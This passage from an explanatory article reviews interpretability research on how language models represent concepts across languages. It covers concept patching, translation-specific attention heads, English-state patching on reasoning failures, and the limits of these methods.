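| "jupe" | The inserted states had no effect |
| "mill", or the Russian word for it | The inserted states also carried an output language |
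| An unrelated word | The replacement disrupted the model |

"Moulin" is informative because neither Estonian nor French contributed to the inserted states. The model has to produce the French word for a concept that came from Spanish and Polish words.

Dumas and colleagues began with a simpler experiment on Llama 2 7B. One prompt translated "book" from German into Italian, and the other translated "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the state of the first prompt's last token into the second prompt, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it wrote "limone", Italian for lemon, and at later layers it wrote "libro", Italian for book. Information about the output language therefore reaches the last token several layers before the concept does.

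Replacing the state at the end of the prompt did not produce "book" in Chinese at any of these layers. That result, which is needed to separate the concept from the language, appeared when the replacement was made at the word to be translated instead, starting at any layer up to about 15. After that, the last token already contained the concept.

The result still had two possible explanations. The model might represent "book" the same way in every language, or it might represent German "Buch" as a German word and have a separate procedure for translating between each pair of languages. In the second case, averaging states from several languages should produce a confused mixture. Dumas and colleagues averaged over prompts with five input languages, and the probability of the correct Chinese word was higher than with a single source prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same two languages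 did not raise it. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, showed the same improvement.

This is good evidence against completely separate representations, but language and concept could still be partly entangled. Suppose each state is the sum of a shared concept part of length 1 and a part of length 1 specific to that concept in that language, all at right angles. Averaging the states for one concept in five languages leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the specific part to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. The average would translate better than any single state, even though half of each state's squared length comes from the entangled part. Mathewson found a part specific to both concept and language in NLLB-200.

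The averaged states also work outside translation. When Dumas and colleagues inserted them into a prompt that asks for definitions, Llama 2 described the inserted concept about as well as when given the word itself. They scored the definitions automatically, by similarity to dictionary definitions, and tested only simple concepts that a picture could show. The result might not hold for a word such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

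Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, offer different evidence that models don't translate with a separate procedure for each pair of languages. They could largely predict translation scores from a model's ability in each language, with no extra term for the pair. Many components that influenced translation also influenced single-language tasks. Further training on text in single languages produced much of the improvement that training on aligned documents did.

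### Following one model through training

Körner and colleagues applied concept patching at each of their 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. They took nouns from Multi-SimLex and formed 256 pairs of concepts, like "mill" and "skirt", that share no words in any of the languages. For each translation direction, they averaged the inserted states over many pairs of other languages. For French to English, they used all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. They compared the accuracy after patching with the model's ordinary accuracy on the inserted word in the same direction.

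For most translation directions, patching was at least as accurate as ordinary translation, even at early checkpoints. To test whether English representations came first, a control experiment inserted states from a prompt that repeats an English word. When the output language was English, these states initially worked slightly better than the multilingual averages. When it was Chinese or Russian, the averages worked at least as well throughout training. The model therefore did not go through a long stage in which only English had usable concepts.

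EuroLLM's first checkpoint comes after roughly 48 billion tokens, which may be too late to show how the model began to translate. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size on nine languages and saved it every 185 million tokens. Between 7 and 15 billion tokens, it copied up to 56 percent of its answers on a word-translation test from the prompt. At around 11 billion tokens, it first translated words that share no tokens with their translations. If EuroLLM learned at a similar pace, it had passed this stage before its first checkpoint.

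Körner and colleagues also had native speakers examine the patched answers, which changed how the accuracy figures should be interpreted. French "avocat" means both "avocado" and "attorney". The model translated it as "avocado" without patching and "attorney" with patching, and the answer in the word list was "attorney". Both translations are correct, so the gain came from a change of sense. Averaging over many languages favours the sense that most of their words share, because few languages use one word for both senses.

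Other gains came from less copying. The model copied French "tour" into English unchanged, but after patching it wrote the expected "tower". Here the answer did become correct, but the model may already have been able to translate the word before patching and failed because it tended to copy. Higher accuracy after patching is therefore poor evidence that the averaged state represents the concept better than the original one.

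The speakers also gave credit where the automatic score did not, labelling more answers partly right, such as "drink" for "liquor" or "dress" for "skirt", than completely wrong. Patching did worst on rare words. For the rarest words in French and Spanish, it produced more errors than ordinary translation, which suggests the model matches rare concepts less well across languages.

One comparison shows that the replacement is incomplete. When the inserted state came from a prompt with the same two languages as the target prompt, accuracy was often lower than in ordinary translation, especially for languages with less training text. The two prompts were meant to differ only in the word to be translated, so a full replacement should not have lowered accuracy. Körner and colleagues suggest that some information about the original word survives, which is plausible because the tokens after "seelik"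 can attend to its state in the layers before the replacement starts.

The results differed for OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on a corpus intended to be English. Patching from other languages also worked, but states from the English copying control generally worked better, most clearly early in training. A model can thus develop some shared concepts from the small amount of non-English text in an English corpus, but these concepts seem to match less well across languages than in a model trained on many languages.

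### Separate attention heads for language and meaning

Concept patching changes a whole hidden state, so it doesn't show which parts of the model are responsible for the result. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads, the units within each attention layer that work in parallel to collect information from other tokens. It studies whole-sentence translation in 20 directions, all to or from English, using models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

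Their normal prompts contained five example translations and no instructions. They then damaged the examples in two ways. To remove the target language, they replaced the example translations with correct translations into a mixture of other languages. To remove the correspondence in meaning, they replaced them with random sentences in the right language. For each head, they inserted its average output on normal prompts into a run on a damaged prompt, and measured the change in the probability of the correct next token $y$:

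$$\Delta=\log P(y\mid\text{damaged prompt, head restored})-\log P(y\mid\text{damaged prompt})$$

A head counts as a language head if its $\Delta$ is large after the first kind of damage, and as a translation head if its $\Delta$ is large after the second. Fewer than 1 percent of heads had a clear effect, and they were mostly the same heads in all 20 translation directions.

The two groups were mostly separate. For the top 5 percent of heads in each group, the Jaccard index (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) was 0.13, which means about 23 percent of the heads in one group were also in the other. This is more than the roughly 5 percent overlap expected by chance.

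Lasnier and colleagues next gave the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 a sentence with no instruction or examples, and added the average outputs of about 1 percent of the heads from each group. The model translated about as well as when they asked it to. Adding the outputs of only one group worked much worse. Taking the translation heads' outputs from a different pair of languages made the translations only slightly worse, except in directions involving Wolof, which the model handles badly.

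The effect of removing heads depended on the direction of translation. When the model translated out of English, removing 1 percent of the language heads made it switch between languages within a sentence. Removing translation heads lowered quality more gradually, and the model often repeated the source. When it translated into English, it kept writing English whichever group was removed, but removing the translation heads severely damaged the content. English seems to be the model's default output, which the language heads override. Removing the same number of random heads did much less harm.

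These averages come from many sentences, so they can't contain the meaning of any one sentence. They cause the model to produce something equivalent to the source, but the model still has to compute that equivalent. The study therefore shows that models have a shared mechanism for translating, which is a different claim from "dog" and "perro" having a shared representation.

### Correcting wrong answers with English states

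Ravisankar and colleagues tested whether poor matching with English causes errors on reading and reasoning questions. To measure matching on single questions, they introduced the Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI), which uses the answer options as mismatched items. In their example, the story "I am a cat" has two possible endings, "Meow!" and "Woof!", and the French version has "Miaou!" and "Ouaf!".

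The researcher extracts a vector for the story with each ending in each language. The two matched pairs have the same ending in English and French, and the two mismatched pairs have different endings in the two languages. DALI is 1 if both matched pairs have higher cosine similarity than both mismatched pairs, and 0 otherwise. The strict version also requires both matched pairs to have higher cosine similarity than the pair of English texts and the pair of French texts.

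With only two options, DALI is easy to pass. If the four similarities fell in random order, one question in six would pass. The strict version compares six similarities, so one question in fifteen would pass in random order. On Hindi stories, 92.9 percent of questions passed DALI at layer 14 but only 64.9 percent passed the strict version. A third measure applies MEXA, the two-way retrieval score, to the story or passage without its options.

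Ravisankar and colleagues compared questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in both English and another language with questions it answered correctly only in English. The first group passed more often in 30 of 33 comparisons, which applied three measures to each of 11 combinations of language and benchmark. Eight of the differences were significant, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The count of 30 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three measures use the same questions and are far from independent.

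They then used patching to look for a cause. The model answered 148 questions from the reading test Belebele correctly in English but incorrectly in Italian. For each question, they ran the English version, copied one hidden state into the Italian run at the same layer, and checked whether the model now chose the right letter. The state came from either the last token of the prompt or the one before it.

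At the last token, the correction rate rose sharply from layer 16 and reached almost 100 percent in the final layer. That final rate is trivial because the state there directly determines the answer, so copying the English state makes the model give its English answer. At the second-to-last token, the rate jumped at layer 14 and fell again in later layers, by which time the answer in the Italian run was already determined. Copying the English state at layer 14 corrected 102 of the failures (68.9 percent).

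Some of these corrections could occur because the English state already encodes "the answer is B". As a control, Ravisankar and colleagues copied the state from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. This state would work equally well if the patch transferred only the letter, or if any disturbance were enough to change a wrong answer. The second possibility is a real concern because every question in the test starts out wrong. They report that 41.2 percent of the failures, or 61 questions, changed to the correct answer only when the state came from the equivalent English question.

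The 41.2 percent figure for layer 14 is the difference between the two correction rates, which implies that the unrelated questions corrected about 28 percent of failures. The two descriptions agree only if the equivalent question also corrected every failure that the unrelated one did. The figure is near the top of the range because layer 14 is one of the layers where the difference was largest. In other languages, the largest differences were also concentrated in a few middle layers.

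The control shows that the patch carries something specific to the question from English to Italian and that the Italian run can use it, but this may not be the meaning of the passage. By layer 14, the English run may already have compared the passage with the options and found the right one, and the state near the end of the prompt could contain that conclusion. The patch would then supply the result of the English run's reasoning, and the original error could have come from weaker reasoning in Italian rather than a mismatch with English.

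Two further controls would help separate these explanations. The first would patch from a third language in which the model answers correctly, to check whether the source has to be English. The second would patch from an Italian paraphrase of the question that the model answers correctly. If the paraphrase corrects as many failures as the English question, the benefit comes from patching from a successful run and has little to do with matching between languages.

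### Similar features that are not interchangeable

Two languages' states can score higher on similarity measures without becoming easier to exchange. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with school mathematics problems in six languages. They used five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202.

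They trained two sparse autoencoders at each layer, each with 128 features active at a time. The first learned only to rebuild the states, while the second also learned to give similar features to the same problem in different languages. As intended, the second autoencoder raised CKA at nearly every layer. CKA measures how similarly two spaces arrange the same items.

The patching test took the features that were active for the same problem in both of two languages and replaced their values in one language with the values from the other. Bogdanov and Huang then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed at the end of its reasoning, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero if they stay the same. They subtracted the change from a swap within one language and divided by the average number of swapped features $m$:

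$$\text{disruption per feature}=\frac{\bar D_{\text{between languages}}-\bar D_{\text{within a language}}}{m}$$

A low value means that the two languages' values can stand in for each other. The table compares the second autoencoder with the first.

| Model | Features active in both languages, first autoencoder (%) | Average rise in CKA | Layers with less disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62 | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
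| Qwen3 4B | 13–51 | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6 | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17 | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Llama had the largest rise in CKA, but swapping became less disruptive in fewer than half of its layers. In Gemma, swapping became more disruptive in every layer. At layer 28, for example, the share of swaps that changed the most likely next token rose from 22 to 44 percent.

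The models were the same in both conditions, and only the description of their hidden states changed. The experiment therefore shows that training a transformation to make languages look alike can raise a similarity score without finding features that the model treats alike. It doesn't show that CKA on the original hidden states is misleading, although that may also be true.

Low disruption could also mean that the model ignores the swapped features. Bogdanov and Huang checked this by taking values from a different problem or shuffling the values among the swapped features. In 25 of 28 comparisons, these swaps disrupted the output more than values from the same problem did, so the features usually mattered. However, many of the most widely shared features responded to the ends of sentences or to phrases that introduce an answer, so the languages may share the structure of a written solution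 more than the mathematics in it.

### Limits of patching

The choice of scoring rule can create or hide a patching effect. Many studies check only the first token of the answer, which is quick but can count a wrong word as correct. Körner and colleagues point out that "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, the model translated German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French as "irréparable" instead of "erroné". It had copied the first token, "irr", and completed it to form a French word with a different meaning.

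First-token scoring can also miss correct answers that begin with a different token from the expected answer. Dumas and colleagues reduced this problem by accepting the first token of every synonym in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. Körner and colleagues tried BabelNet with a larger set of words, but it listed street names for LSD under "acid", so they scored whole words and had people check the answers. Relying on the first token is less of a problem when locating components. Lasnier and colleagues found largely the same important heads whether they examined the first token of a translation or a later one.

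Patched states can also be unlike anything the model normally produces. The average of $k$ vectors of length 1, with a cosine of $c$ between every two of them, has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}}$$

With 42 source prompts and a cosine of 0.7 between their vectors, the average is 16 percent shorter than the original vectors. It may also lack details that ordinary states always have, such as the features of a particular language. Steering is similarly sensitive to the size of the added vectors. Lasnier and colleagues got the best translations by multiplying these vectors by between 0.5 and 3, while much larger factors could break the model's output. A patch may therefore fail because the resulting state is unnatural, not because the model lacks a shared concept. One check is to insert the average for "skirt" into the prompt that already translates "skirt". If the model no longer writes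 "jupe", the method is causing errors.

A successful patch shows that the inserted state is sufficient to produce the answer, but the model may not normally rely on it. EuroLLM might usually translate "seelik" through associations between Estonian and French words, and still be able to use a shared state when a researcher supplies one. To test this, the researcher could estimate the direction that words for "skirt" have in common in other languages, then subtract the component in that direction from the state for "seelik" during an ordinary run. As a control, they could instead subtract an equally large component in the direction of an unrelated concept. If only the first change prevents the model from writing "jupe", the model needed the shared component in that prompt. If neither does, the model may be able to produce the word without it, or the estimated direction may have missed part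 of what the languages share.
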